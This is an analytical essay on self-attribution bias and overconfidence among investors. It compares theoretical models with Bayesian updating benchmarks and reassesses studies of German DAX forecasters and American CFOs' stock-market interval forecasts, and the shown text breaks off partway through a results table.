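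Investors in this model receive one private signal about what a share is worth. As public news arrives, they revise their estimate of that signal's accuracy, not of their general ability. News confirms the signal if it points the same way, for example if good news follows a decision to buy. Confirming news raises their confidence a lot, and other news lowers it only a little.

In their simulation, Daniel and colleagues measured investors' confidence as the precision they attribute to their signal (1 divided by the variance of its error). Confirming news raises this precision by 75%, and disconfirming news lowers it by 10%. One piece of each therefore leaves investors 57.5% more confident (1.75 × 0.9 = 1.575).

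Suppose the share is worth 0 but the private signal indicates a value of 1. Investors begin with the right amount of confidence, and because the signal is as reliable as what they knew beforehand, the price moves to 0.5. If they were unbiased, the average price would then fall steadily towards 0 as public news came in. With the bias, it keeps rising until it reaches 0.74 in period 16, then starts to fall. The public news is noisy, so at first about half of it confirms the mistaken signal, and each confirmation adds more confidence than a contradiction removes.

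The price comes back down for two reasons. First, the accumulated public news becomes more reliable than any private signal. Second, news counts as confirming only while the private signal lies within two standard deviations of the average of all public news so far. After about thirty announcements, a signal of 1 lies outside that range if the public average is near 0. From then on, every announcement lowers investors' confidence.

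The price shows momentum as it climbs and reversal as it falls. Daniel and Hirshleifer later pointed out that simpler errors produce only one of these patterns. If investors only overreact to a private signal, the price overshoots and then reverses, without momentum, and if they only underreact, it drifts in one direction and never reverses. They also called the updating rule "admittedly ad hoc", though several similar rules gave roughly the same results in the original paper.

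In Gervais and Odean's model, a trader gives too much weight to successes but the right weight to failures. In the 1998 model, investors also give too little weight to bad news about their judgement. They can even gain confidence from news that means nothing. In the simplest version, the public signal is practically a coin toss, but investors still trust their private signal more whenever the two signals agree.

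In Gervais and Odean's model, an unbiased market maker sets a price that is right on average given what he knows, so overconfidence makes prices more volatile without making later returns predictable. In the 1998 model, the overconfident investors set the price themselves, so their mistakes create patterns in returns that others could in principle exploit.

Daniel and colleagues found some support for their explanation in Japan. Researchers had found strong momentum in the United States and Europe but little or none in Japan, and a review of 23 Japanese studies had found essentially no tendency to explain results in a self-flattering way. The model predicts this pattern, but Japan's stock market differs from Western ones in many other ways. Momentum followed by reversal is also weak evidence for self-attribution bias, because two rival models from the same period produced both patterns from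 other mistakes. In one, investors misread random changes in company earnings as trends. In the other, some traders look only at recent prices and others only at news.

### Predictions that researchers can test

Some predictions concern what people believe, and others concern how they trade. They follow from Gervais and Odean's model unless stated otherwise.

1. After a success, confidence rises by more than the Bayesian benchmark. After a failure, it falls by the right amount in Gervais and Odean's model and by too little in the 1998 model. A test needs the benchmark, because even an unbiased person may respond more strongly to one kind of outcome than to the other.
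2. People with the best records are the most confident, but people with moderately good records are the most overconfident. So a study that finds high confidence among the very successful has not yet found overconfidence.
3. Overconfidence grows during the first part of a career and then declines, unless the bias is strong enough to prevent learning. The early rise is the more telling half of this prediction, since almost any theory in which people learn from experience predicts the decline.
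4. Overconfidence fades sooner where feedback is frequent and clear. The model counts time in results, so a day trader should get through the overconfident stage much faster than someone who makes one long-term forecast a year.
5. If success means having accurate information, people state narrower confidence intervals after a hit than after a miss, and narrower ones than their accuracy justifies. Some narrowing is reasonable, because a hit is evidence of accuracy.
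6. Traders trade more after successes, and earn less than their information would allow. Individual investors do trade more after high returns, as Daniel and Hirshleifer report. But high returns also give investors more money to trade with, so a rise in trading is weaker evidence than a direct measure of what they believe about their skill.
7. Among people with the same record, those who overcount their successes more are more overconfident. To test this, researchers have to measure the bias and the overconfidence separately in the same people.

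## What would an unbiased person learn from success and failure?

The rules of probability seldom call for a symmetric response, in which confidence falls after a failure by as much as it rises after a success. An unbiased person may respond much more to failure than to success, or the reverse, and a person who responds equally to both may be badly biased. *The Dynamics of Overconfidence*, a study of German stock-market forecasters, nevertheless treats equal responses as a sign of "some degree of rational learning".

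### One success or one failure

Gervais and Odean's trader shows the problem after a single trade. As before, she is equally likely to have high ability, which means being right 90% of the time, or low ability, which means being right 50% of the time. Her expected ability is therefore 0.70, which is also the chance she should give herself of succeeding on her first trade. The figures below are worked examples, not measurements of real traders.

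| Learning bias factor (γ) | Expected ability after a success | Expected ability after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 0.757 (+0.057) | 0.567 (−0.133) |
| 2 | 0.813 (+0.113) | 0.567 (−0.133) |
| 2.78 | 0.833 (+0.133) | 0.567 (−0.133) |

An unbiased trader loses more than twice as much confidence after a failure as she gains after a success. For the trader with a γ of 2, the loss and the gain are almost equal.

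A trader responds equally to success and failure when γ is 2.78. This is also the threshold, worked out earlier, at which experience stops teaching a low-ability trader that her ability is low. A researcher who took equal responses as a sign of good learning would therefore approve of a trader who never learns that her ability is low, and might think the unbiased trader is too hard on herself.

If the task is harder, the unbiased pattern reverses. Suppose good traders are right 50% of the time and poor ones 10%. An unbiased trader who thinks she is equally likely to be good or poor expects to succeed 30% of the time. Her estimate of her own success rate rises by 13.3 percentage points after a success and falls by only 5.7 after a failure. Anyone comparing the two changes would say she has self-attribution bias.

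### Why the rarer outcome should change her mind more

Before she sees an outcome, an unbiased person should expect her belief to stay where it is on average. If she thought that tomorrow's trade would, on balance, make her more confident, she would already have a reason to be more confident today. So for any trader who learns without bias,

chance of success × rise after success = chance of failure × fall after failure

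In the first example, 0.7 × 0.057 and 0.3 × 0.133 both come to 0.04. They match because the chance that she is highly able and succeeds, plus the chance that she is highly able and fails, must equal the chance that she is highly able.

*The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general proof and gives an example. An analyst watching a series of successes and failures starts with two hypotheses she considers equally likely, that the success rate is exactly 50% and that it could be anything from 0 to 100%. Five successes in a row raise her probability for the second hypothesis to 84%. A sixth success, which she now considers about 80% likely, would raise it by only 6 percentage points. A failure, about 20% likely, would lower it by 24 points. Weighted by their probabilities, the rise and the fall cancel exactly.

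The ratio between the two responses depends only on how likely she thinks success is:

| Chance she gives to success | Unbiased fall after failure, as a multiple of the rise after success |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.43 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 70% | 2.3 |
| 80% | 4 |
| 90% | 9 |

An unbiased person should respond equally to success and failure only if they think the two are equally likely. If they are confident, they expect to succeed, so they have little to learn from success and a lot to learn from failure.

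Under the rule, a person also can't treat every outcome as support for the same belief. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* cites the priest Friedrich Spee, who described in 1631 how courts reasoned about accused witches. Courts took either a bad life or a good one as proof of a woman's guilt, because they held that witches pretend to be virtuous. A trader reasons in the same way if she takes her gains as proof of skill and her losses as proof that she is ahead of a foolish market.

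Someone can obey the rule and still learn badly. A trader's beliefs change by zero on average if she ignores all evidence, and also if she always changes them half as much as she should.

### Confidence intervals after a hit and a miss

The same reasoning applies to a forecaster who states 90% intervals and believes they are accurate. She expects nine outcomes to fall inside her intervals for every one that falls outside. If she narrows her interval by 1 point after each hit, she should widen it by about 9 points after a miss. If she widened it by less, she could predict that her future intervals would be narrower on average, and she would have no reason to wait before narrowing them. For an 80% interval, she should widen by about four times as much after a miss as she narrows after a hit.

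Some statisticians build this ratio into automatic forecasts. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) describes a procedure that checks each 90% interval against the weather that followed. After a miss, the procedure widens the next interval by 0.9 of a fixed step, and after a hit, it narrows the interval by 0.1 of a step. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that, for a closely related procedure with a constant step, the long-run share of misses approaches the intended level for any sequence of outcomes.

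If the steps were equal, nine hits and one miss would leave the interval 8 points narrower, and it would keep shrinking until misses became as common as hits. The forecaster from earlier, whose errors have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, needs a 90% interval that extends about 33 points to either side of her best guess. With equal steps, it would settle at around 13.5 points to either side and contain the outcome only half the time, although she would still call it a 90% interval. A forecaster who responds equally to hits and misses could therefore become severely overprecise, whether she does so because she takes too much credit for her hits or because she doesn't consider how often hits and misses should occur.

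The nine-to-one ratio is approximate for two reasons. A forecaster's interval depends on her belief about the variance of the outcome, and an unbiased change in that belief doesn't translate exactly into an unbiased change in the interval's width. The size of her error also matters, not just whether the outcome fell inside the interval.

Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020), in *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, work out how a Bayesian would revise a belief about variance when she already knows the average outcome. Rearranged slightly, their formula is

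new variance = (*n* × old variance + error²) / (*n* + 1)

Here *n* is the number of past observations that her belief counts for, so a larger *n* means she holds it more firmly. The table applies the formula to the same forecaster, assuming *n* = 10.

| Size of her error (points) | Hit or miss | New 90% interval (points either side) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hit | 31.4 |
| 10 | Hit | 31.8 |
| 20 | Hit | 32.9 (no change) |
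| 30 | Hit | 34.7 |
| 40 | Miss | 37.1 |
| 60 | Miss | 43.2 |

Her interval widens whenever the error is larger than one standard deviation, which here is 20 points. An error of 30 points is a hit, but it is larger than she expected, so she should widen her interval. If her errors follow a bell curve, this will happen after about a quarter of her hits. A researcher who recorded only hits and misses might wrongly count this widening as a mistake.

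On average, a miss should raise this forecaster's estimate of the variance nine times as much as a hit lowers it. The average widening of her interval after a miss should be closer to eight times the average narrowing after a hit, because the interval's width depends on the square root of the variance.

The more firmly she holds her belief, the less she changes it after each result. If her belief carried the weight of a hundred observations instead of ten, an error of 60 points would widen her interval by only 1.3 points on each side instead of 10.3. A small response to a bad miss may therefore come from a firmly held belief, whether or not that firmness is justified, rather than from making excuses.

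### How a benchmark can change the verdict

Psychologists have faced this problem in experiments on optimism, which test whether people learn more from good news than from bad. In *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating*, Kuzmanovic and Rigoux (2017) asked 27 people to estimate the average person's risk and their own for each of 80 misfortunes, such as cancer and car theft. Participants then saw what the researchers presented as the true average and estimated their own risk again.

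Even an unbiased participant would respond differently to good and bad news here. Suppose a woman puts the average risk of some misfortune at 40% and her own at 30%. The method Kuzmanovic and Rigoux used implies that she should lower her estimate of her own risk by 8.4 points if she learns that the average is really 30%, but raise it by 9.1 points if she learns that it is 50%, even though her error about the average is 10 points in both cases.

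The participants changed their estimates by 7.5 points on average after good news and 6.5 after bad, a difference of 1 point in favour of good news. Kuzmanovic and Rigoux calculated that a Bayesian with the same starting beliefs would have changed their estimates by 11.0 points after good news and 12.0 after bad. Compared with this benchmark, the participants' bias was about 2 points, twice as large as it first appeared.

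Other researchers have used a benchmark to argue that there was no bias. Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*, concluded that the apparent preference for good news was a statistical artefact, and found no evidence of such a preference in five experiments of their own. A reply, *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, applied Shah and colleagues' calculations to older data from 32 people and found that participants departed further from the Bayesian answer after bad news than after good.

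These experiments concern risks, not skill, so they can't settle whether traders learn too much from success. They show that correcting for the benchmark can enlarge a bias or remove it, and that researchers can't tell which without doing the calculation. The calculation can also be wrong. Kuzmanovic and Rigoux point out that their benchmark used each person's estimate of a risk but not how sure the person was of it. Someone with good reason to be sure of her estimate should change it less.

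### What a valid test needs

To test a trader for self-attribution bias, researchers need to know what she believed before the outcome and how firmly she believed it. They must ask her in advance, because knowing the result may change how she remembers her earlier confidence. They also need the probability of success at each level of ability, which determines how much a success or failure can reveal about hers. They can then compute the Bayesian benchmark for each outcome and compare it with how she responded.

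The benchmark has to start from the person's own belief, even if that belief is wrong. In the earlier example, the new trader puts her odds of high ability at 9 to 1 instead of even. Her expected ability is 0.86, and without any learning bias it rises by 0.017 after a success and falls by 0.103 after a failure. If researchers computed her benchmark from even odds, they would expect a rise of 0.057 and a fall of 0.133. They would conclude that she gives her successes far too little weight, even though her only error is her starting belief.

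*Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions* (2025) addressed this problem by studying people who judged whether candidates were above a certain standard. The analysis calculated what each evaluator should have believed after seeing a piece of evidence, given their starting belief, and then checked whether anything beyond this benchmark influenced their answer.

Researchers should also compare each response with its own benchmark before comparing success with failure. *A descriptive Bayesian account of optimism in belief revision* found that people often respond too little to evidence of every kind, and Kuzmanovic and Rigoux's participants did so after both good and bad news. Suppose one trader's expected ability rises by 0.029 after a success and falls by 0.067 after a failure. Both changes are half the unbiased ones, so she learns too slowly but does not favour success. Suppose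 another trader's expected ability rises by 0.057 and falls by 0.067. Her two changes are closer in size, but she favours success because she learns fully from it and only half as much as she should from failure.

When the probabilities are unknown, researchers can still check whether beliefs drift upwards across a large group. Suppose 100 traders each start out believing they have a 50% chance of having high ability, and half of them do. About 70 will succeed on the first trade and 30 will fail. If they are unbiased, the rises in their expected ability will total about 4, and so will the falls. If they all have a γ of 2, the rises will total 7.9 while the falls still total about 4, so the group's average confidence will increase. This check works only if the group's starting beliefs are correct on average. A group that starts out overconfident will become less confident on average if it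 learns without bias, and that fall could hide a bias towards success.

Economists have devised more general tests from the same rule, but not all of them suit the search for self-attribution bias. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) compare how much people's beliefs move with how much more certain they become. For an unbiased person the two quantities are equal on average, whatever evidence she receives. The beliefs of more than 3,000 forecasters of political events moved about 20% more than they should have. But the test cannot detect any error in a change that starts from a belief of exactly 50%, so it would miss the bias of a trader making her first trade with even odds. Augenblick and Rabin note that other tests are better at detecting a steady drift towards one conclusion, which is how a trader's beliefs move if she keeps taking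 too much credit for her successes.

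## How did German stock-market forecasters respond to being right or wrong?

Richard Deaves, Erik Lüders and Michael Schröder studied forecasters who stated 90% intervals every month before they knew the outcome, which is part of what a valid test needs. Their study, *The Dynamics of Overconfidence*, came out as a discussion paper in 2005 and as a journal article in 2010. In both versions, the forecasters adjusted their intervals by about as much after a hit as after a miss, but the authors changed their interpretation of this result. The detailed figures below come from the 2005 draft.

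### The ZEW survey

The Centre for European Economic Research (ZEW) in Mannheim has surveyed financial professionals every month since December 1991, asking where they expect inflation, interest rates and share prices to be in six months. During the study, the panel had about 350 members, most of them at banks, insurers or the investment departments of large companies. At first they only had to say whether each figure would rise, fall or stay the same. From February 2003, ZEW also asked them to forecast the value of the DAX, an index of the 30 largest companies on the Frankfurt stock exchange, and to give lower and upper bounds that should contain the true value with 90% probability.

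About 250 members answered questions about themselves in September 2003. They had worked in financial markets for 15 years on average, 95% were men, and 82% based their forecasts on their own research.

Forecasting the DAX was not part of the job for many of the forecasters. Brückbauer and Schröder (2021), in *Data Resource Profile*, estimate that between 37% and 54% of members, depending on the year, also forecast the index outside the ZEW survey. The others may have had little reason to check how their answers turned out. ZEW sends the questionnaire to the same address each month, and the person who fills it in can change without ZEW knowing. So when an interval widens after a miss, a different person may have given the wider one.

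### From six months to one

The forecasters predicted the market six months ahead but answered every month, so their forecasts overlapped and one shock could make several of them wrong. Deaves, Lüders and Schröder had just over two years of data, which contain only about four separate half-years. They estimated that they would need ten years of data to get even a barely adequate number. Instead, they worked out what each six-month forecast interval implied about the following month.

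The researchers assumed that each forecaster expected the DAX to grow at a steady rate, with monthly returns that were independent and equally variable. Uncertainty then grows with the square root of time, so the six-month interval is √6, or about 2.45, times as wide as the one-month interval. Suppose the DAX stands at 4,000, and a forecaster expects it to reach 4,240 in six months, with a range from 3,700 to 4,700. This implies a one-month forecast of 4,039, with a range from 3,819 to 4,227. The researchers count a hit if the DAX stands at 4,100 a month later, and a miss if it stands at 4,300.

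The forecaster never stated this one-month range, so she would have to do the same calculation to learn that she had missed it. The researchers admit that it takes "a leap in faith" to suppose that people check their forecasts this way. She would probably notice that the DAX had risen much faster than she expected, but that is not quite the same as knowing she had missed the range. If the conversion often misclassifies hits and misses, the forecasters' true response is probably larger than the one the researchers measured.

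### How narrow the intervals were

The researchers first compared the forecasters' six-month intervals with the DAX's past volatility. At each date, they used the standard deviation of half-year returns over the previous ten years to calculate how wide a 90% interval should be. The forecasters' average interval was much narrower than this benchmark throughout. The gap grew in the first year, when the DAX rose by 60% and the forecasters narrowed their ranges.

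Hit rates are better evidence of overprecision than narrow ranges are, because a forecaster who expected calmer markets than in the previous ten years had some reason to state a narrower range. In the best month about 80% of the implied one-month intervals contained the outcome, and in many months fewer than half did. All the forecasters were predicting the same DAX, so a single surprise could make nearly everyone miss, and one bad month would prove little. But a well-calibrated group would have had hit rates above 80% in most months, and this group hardly ever did.

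Most forecasters were right between 40% and 70% of the time. Twenty-two had perfect records, but they had answered the survey only twice on average, compared with 16.7 times for the whole sample. Someone with a 50% chance of being right each time will get two out of two a quarter of the time, so many of these people were probably lucky.

Merkle and Schreiber (2024), in *Learning to be overprecise*, repeated the study with 20 years of ZEW data and more than 40,000 intervals. They found overprecision throughout and no sign that the forecasters were learning as a group. In a talk on this work, Merkle (2024) said that the intervals contained the outcome 42% of the time on average. If errors follow a bell curve, the intervals would have to be about three times as wide to contain 90% of outcomes.

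### Wider after a miss, narrower after a hit

To see whether forecasters responded to their results, Deaves, Lüders and Schröder measured each person's interval relative to everyone else's. Relative width is a forecaster's own width divided by the average width that month, so a value of 1.2 means that her interval is 20% wider than average. (The conversion to one month shrinks every interval by the same factor, so it affects who counts as having hit, but not the relative widths.) They then estimated

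change in relative width = *a* + *b* × RIGHT

where RIGHT is 1 if her previous interval contained the outcome and 0 if it did not. The average change after a miss is therefore *a*, and the average change after a hit is *a* + *b*.

From 4,966 observations, the researchers estimated *a* at 0.046 and *b* at −0.090, so relative width rose by 0.046 after a miss and fell by 0.044 after a hit. A forecaster whose interval matches the monthly average of 1,000 points would widen it by 46 points after a miss and narrow it by 44 after a hit, relative to her colleagues. The researchers could not reject the hypothesis that the two changes were equal in size.

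Being right or wrong accounted for only 0.4% of the variation in these month-to-month changes in relative width (an R-squared of 0.004). Together with the estimate of *b*, this implies that the changes had a standard deviation of about 0.7, far larger than the 0.09 difference between the responses to a hit and a miss. Some of this noise could come from careless answers and changes in who was answering.

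The direction of the difference was consistent, though. When the researchers ran the regression separately for each of 25 months, *b* was negative in 24. This is more convincing than the very small p-values for the pooled data. Merkle has questioned the standard errors behind those p-values, and the 4,966 answers concern only 25 movements of the DAX, so they carry less information than 4,966 independent answers would.

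### Three readings of one result

The researchers had expected success to raise overconfidence by more than failure lowered it, as self-attribution bias implies. They found equal responses instead, and wrote in their 2005 draft that this was, strictly speaking, inconsistent with the bias. Yet in the abstract they stressed that successful forecasters had become more overconfident, "in conformity to" Gervais and Odean's model. They reasoned that the forecasters were already overprecise, so those who narrowed their intervals after a success were adding to their error.

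They also considered the objection that a hit is evidence of skill, so forecasters are right to narrow their intervals somewhat after one. They checked how often the forecasters who had just been right were right in other months. In every month, this group's previous hit rate was at most about 65%, and its hit rate the following month was usually far short of 90% too, so forecasters with that record need wider intervals even after a hit.

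That is a good argument that the forecasters learned too little from their records as a whole, but it does not show that they treated hits and misses differently. A hit was also some evidence of future accuracy. In the same figures, forecasters who were right in one month were right in the next about 16 percentage points more often, on average, than those who had been wrong. Part of the reason may be that some people always state wider intervals than others.

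By 2010 the authors had changed their emphasis. In the abstract of the published article, they no longer mentioned Gervais and Odean, and they interpreted the equal adjustments as a sign of partly rational learning. In a later summary of the finding, two of them, Deaves and Schröder, wrote with Jin Lei that forecasters adjusted their intervals according to past success and that this was consistent with learning.

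Merkle thinks the article misinterprets its critical result, and he reads the equal responses as evidence for self-attribution bias. By the nine-to-one standard for 90% intervals, a forecaster who responds equally to hits and misses gives far too little weight to her misses. Merkle, not the article, is right about how an unbiased person would learn. But the regression could not measure how strongly forecasters responded to each outcome, which both interpretations require.

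### Why the two responses had to come out equal

The difficulty lies in relative width. In any month the relative widths of all the forecasters average exactly 1, because each is a width divided by the average. If the same people answer in two successive months, the changes in their relative widths must therefore average zero. Any rise among those who missed has to match a fall among those who hit:

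share of hits × fall after a hit = share of misses × rise after a miss

When half the forecasters hit and half miss, the fall and the rise must be equal, whatever the forecasters did.

Suppose ten forecasters all state intervals 1,000 points wide, and five hit and five miss. The table shows four ways they might respond and what the researchers would measure in each case.

| What the forecasters do next | Relative width after a hit | Relative width after a miss |
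|---|---|---|
| Those who missed widen by 10%, the others change nothing | −0.048 | +0.048 |
| Those who hit narrow by 10%, the others change nothing | −0.053 | +0.053 |
| Those who hit narrow by 5%, those who missed widen by 5% | −0.050 | +0.050 |
| Those who hit widen by 10%, those who missed widen by 20% | −0.043 | +0.043 |

In the first row, people learn only from failure. In the second, they learn only from success, which is the most extreme form of self-attribution bias. In the last row, nobody narrows an interval. The measured responses are equal in every row and close to those in the draft.

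If nine of the ten had hit and the one who missed had widened her interval by 10%, her relative width would have risen by 0.089, and those of the other nine would each have fallen by 0.010. This is the nine-to-one ratio expected of an unbiased forecaster who states 90% intervals. The ratio would also have been nine to one if the nine had narrowed their intervals and the one who missed had left hers unchanged. The ratio between the two measured responses therefore depends on how often forecasters hit and provides no separate information about how they learn.

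The draft's own numbers support this. If the changes average zero, the share of hits must equal *a* divided by the size of *b*, or 0.046/0.090, which is 51%. The regression on experience described below independently gives a miss rate of 49%, and so a hit rate of 51%, for a forecaster with the average 15 years in the market.

The two halves of the sample provide a further check. For each month, the researchers reported how often forecasters who had been right, and those who had been wrong, were right the next month. Chaining these figures gives an approximate hit rate for every month.

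| Period | After a miss | After a hit | Hit rate implied by the regression | Approximate hit rate from the monthly figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2003 to March 2004 | +0.048 | −0.055 | 47% | 50% |
| April 2004 to March 2005 | +0.043 | −0.032 | 57% | 56% |
| Whole sample | +0.046 | −0.044 | 51% | 53% |

If these figures measured learning, they would suggest that forecasters responded a little more to success in the first year and more to failure in the second. A simpler explanation is that hits became more common. This explanation does not fit the figures exactly, partly because members join, leave and skip months, so the changes in relative width do not average exactly zero.

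This arithmetic follows from the definitions in the 2005 draft, so it applies to the 2010 article only to the extent that the article uses the same ones. The equality supports neither "rational learning" nor self-attribution bias, because a hit rate near 50% would produce it under either.

That leaves the gap of 0.09. The intervals of forecasters who missed widened relative to those of forecasters who hit. This suggests some response to the outcome, but a forecaster who happens to state an unusually narrow interval is more likely to miss and is also likely to state a wider one next time, even if she never looks at the result.

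Absolute widths could show which group changed its intervals. If forecasters widen their intervals after misses and narrow them after hits, the average interval should grow after a month in which most people missed. The share of hits varied enough to test this, from roughly 10% in July 2004 to 80% that October in the monthly figures above. Deaves, Lüders and Schröder found no relation between the share of hits and the next change in average width (coefficient 0.002, p = 0.78). With only 25 months of data, this test is weak and could easily have missed a modest effect, but it gives no support to the idea that a group becomes more cautious after being wrong.

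A milder version of the same problem affects absolute widths. A forecaster's interval cannot keep growing or shrinking over a long period, so her widenings and narrowings must roughly cancel. If she hits about half the time, her average widening after a miss will be about as large as her average narrowing after a hit. Merkle argues that equal reactions cause the low hit rate, since they keep it near 50%, short of 90%. But forecasters may instead state narrow intervals for some unrelated reason, hit about half the time as a result, and so show roughly equal reactions. The ratio of the responses alone cannot separate these explanations. Merkle and Schreiber did test other predictions of a Bayesian model, could not confirm them, and concluded that self-attribution bias fits the data better.

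### Forecasters with more years in the market

Deaves, Lüders and Schröder also asked whether forecasters had "learned to be overconfident" over their careers. For this test, they measured each person's overconfidence by how often the actual outcome fell outside her intervals, rather than by relative width. Among 239 forecasters, the fitted miss rate rose by 0.41 percentage points for each year in financial markets, from about 43% for a newcomer to about 55% for someone with 30 years' experience. The relation was statistically significant (p = 0.002), but experience accounted for only 4% of the variation in miss rates between people.

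A forecaster's intervals can miss the outcome more often because they are narrower or because her central forecasts are worse. Self-attribution bias should make her overconfident and so narrow her intervals. The researchers tested the two causes separately and found that forecasters with more experience did not state significantly narrower intervals (p = 0.28), but their central forecasts were less accurate (p = 0.034). They kept this conclusion in 2010, attributing the effect of experience mainly to "knowledge deterioration".

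The researchers suggest that effort declines with maturity and that this outweighs any gain in wisdom. But the data cover only two years, and the DAX rose very steeply at the start of that period. If forecasters who had been through more crashes were more cautious about the recovery, their forecasts would have been too low, and they would have looked less knowledgeable even if they were trying just as hard. Age did not explain the result once the researchers had allowed for experience, but the two were so closely related (a correlation of 0.85) that the data could hardly separate them. The sizes of the effects on certainty and knowledge should also be treated with some caution, because the researchers define both measures on a scale from 0 to 1 but report constants (3.031 and −0.105) that imply average values outside that range.

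None of this fits Gervais and Odean's model very well. A straight line fitted to careers of 1 to 45 years cannot show the early peak in overconfidence that the model predicts. And the rise in more experienced forecasters' miss rate is not the kind the model predicts, because they were no more certain than others.

*Financial Professionals' Overconfidence* (Gloede and Menkhoff, 2014), a study of currency forecasts from the same survey, found the opposite relation, with more experienced forecasters being less overconfident. Gloede and Menkhoff call this result tentative. They asked 105 members to rate their own performance against that of the other forecasters, then compared each rating with the person's true standing, based on several years of monthly forecasts of the dollar against the German mark and later the euro. The forecasters overrated themselves moderately on average, though many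 underrated themselves. Fund managers and people who relied heavily on economic fundamentals were also less overconfident.

These results do not directly contradict the DAX study, because they concern overplacement rather than overprecision, but they share a complication with it. Gloede and Menkhoff found no significant relation between how well people rated themselves and how well they had done. If self-ratings are unrelated to performance, people who forecast well will tend to look less overconfident because they have less room to overrate themselves. Experienced forecasters and fund managers may therefore have looked less overconfident because they had better records, rather than because they understood their own ability better.

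Forecasters who had recently been successful were also more overconfident. Recent success should improve a forecaster's true standing, which on its own would make her less overconfident, so her self-rating must have risen by more than her standing did. This could happen if she took too much credit for her success, or if she remembered recent months better than earlier ones. The finding doesn't show whether recent failures lowered self-ratings by less than recent successes raised them.

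In *Overconfidence, Experience, and Professionalism*, an online experiment with institutional investors, investment advisers and private investors, age and experience had significant but opposite effects on overconfidence. So a sample in which older people are nearly always more experienced, such as the ZEW panel, may show either effect or neither.

### Were the more confident forecasters better?

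Deaves, Lei and Schröder (2015), in *Forecaster Overconfidence and Market Survey Performance*, found that forecasters who stated narrower intervals made smaller errors on average. The more confident forecasters therefore knew something about their own skill, and narrow intervals are not always a sign of error. The study extended the ZEW data to May 2010, for a total of more than 20,000 answers. It kept the conversion to one month but adjusted it for the day each answer arrived.

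The researchers divided forecasters into three groups by the size of their errors, and the least accurate third also had the lowest hit rate. The differences between groups were significant in samples that required at least 5, 10 or 20 answers from each person, but not in the sample that required 30. Forecasters whose predictions swung more from month to month also made larger errors, which the researchers take as a sign that these forecasters trusted their intuition too much.

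Deaves, Lei and Schröder measured experience by the number of surveys a person had answered. Forecast errors fell as that number rose, up to about 60 surveys. Frequent participants may have learned from practice, or they may have been more attentive from the start. Among people who had answered at least 30 surveys, experience had no clear relation to accuracy, which suggests that much of the difference was between regular participants and people who rarely took part.

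A narrow interval by itself is weak evidence of self-attribution bias, because a skilled forecaster who gradually discovers her skill should narrow her intervals. Researchers have to show that the intervals narrow faster than accuracy improves.

### After the market rises

Finally, Deaves, Lüders and Schröder asked whether a rising market makes forecasters as a group more confident. They first added the previous month's DAX return to the regression on relative width and found no effect (p = 0.77). This test could hardly have detected one, because all forecasters experience the same return, and relative width averages 1 every month even if they all become more confident.

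The researchers did find an effect on the average width itself. The average interval became narrower after a month in which the DAX had risen (coefficient −0.057, p = 0.028). If they measured width as a share of the index, as the size of the figures suggests, the interval narrowed by about 0.6% of the index after a 10% rise. Returns from earlier months made no difference, so the effect did not last.

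The authors conclude that the market "does learn to be overconfident through past collective success". But a rise in the DAX is a success only for the forecasters who predicted it, and should not make those who expected a fall more confident in their forecasts. The average width of the forecast ranges followed the return on the index and showed no relation to the share of forecasters who had been right. If forecasters were crediting themselves for accurate predictions, we would expect the opposite pattern.

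Rising prices can also narrow forecasters' intervals without making them more overconfident. Share prices tend to fluctuate less after gains than after losses, so a forecaster may reasonably expect smaller fluctuations after a rise. If she left her upper and lower bounds unchanged, a 10% rise in the DAX would also make her interval about 9% narrower as a share of the index. With 25 monthly observations, the researchers could not separate these effects from an increase in overconfidence.

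## Do American finance chiefs learn from missed stock-market forecasts?

The German study compared each forecaster's interval with everyone else's, so it could not separate learning from success and learning from failure. A survey of American finance chiefs allows a more direct test. Since 2001, researchers at Duke University have asked chief financial officers (CFOs) and other finance executives every quarter to forecast the return on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, over the next year. Each executive gives a best guess, a low figure and a high figure. The return should have a one-in-ten chance of falling below the low figure and the same chance of exceeding the high one, so the range between them is an 80% confidence interval.

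The executives state the one-year interval themselves, so researchers do not have to infer a forecast, as they had to with the German data. Many executives answer again a year later, which shows whether the same person's interval has widened or narrowed.

### Intervals a third as wide as they should be

*Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) analysed 13,346 forecasts from the first ten years of the survey. The finance chiefs' ranges were meant to contain the actual return 80% of the time but did so only 36.3% of the time. The ranges were 14.5 percentage points wide on average, while the middle 80% of one-year returns since 1950 spanned 42.2 points. Even between 2003 and 2006, when the market was calm, the ranges contained the actual return only 59% of the time.

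Boutros and colleagues added surveys up to 2017. In the new surveys, the market's return fell within the executives' forecast ranges even less often, 24.0% of the time, which lowered the rate for the whole period to 31.5%. In the first survey of 2008, none of the 280 executives gave a range that included the following year's return, a loss of 47.2%.

The executives' best guesses averaged 5.0%, as did the actual returns, so on average they were neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic. But if returns follow a bell curve with their historical standard deviation of 17.1 points, an interval of average width (14.3 points) centred on the average return will contain only about 32% of returns. That is almost exactly the observed hit rate, so the narrow intervals are enough to explain it.

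Ben-David and colleagues checked whether the executives were bad with numbers. They asked how many years it would take to turn $1 into $1 million if the money doubled every year. The answer is 20, and 54% of the executives guessed between 19 and 21. Those who guessed badly were no more overprecise than the others. Executives who stated narrow ranges for the S&P 500 also tended to state narrow ranges for the returns on their own companies' investments, so the problem was not limited to the stock market.

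### What changed after a hit and after a miss

Boutros and colleagues found 4,643 cases in which the same person had made forecasts exactly a year apart, and estimated

change in width = α + β × MISS + forecaster effect + survey effect

where MISS is 1 if the earlier interval failed to contain the return and 0 if it contained it. The coefficient β is the gap between the average change after a miss and the average change after a hit. The forecaster effect allows for people whose intervals tend to grow or shrink whatever happens. The survey effect allows for anything that moves everyone's intervals in the same quarter, such as a financial crisis. In another version, the researchers replaced the survey effects with measures of expected and unexpected changes in market volatility.

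| Effects allowed for | Change after a miss (points) | Change after a hit (points) | Gap (β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.6 | −2.7 | 4.4 |
| Forecaster | +1.9 | −3.3 | 5.2 |
| Forecaster and survey (baseline) | +2.0 | −5.6 | 7.5 |
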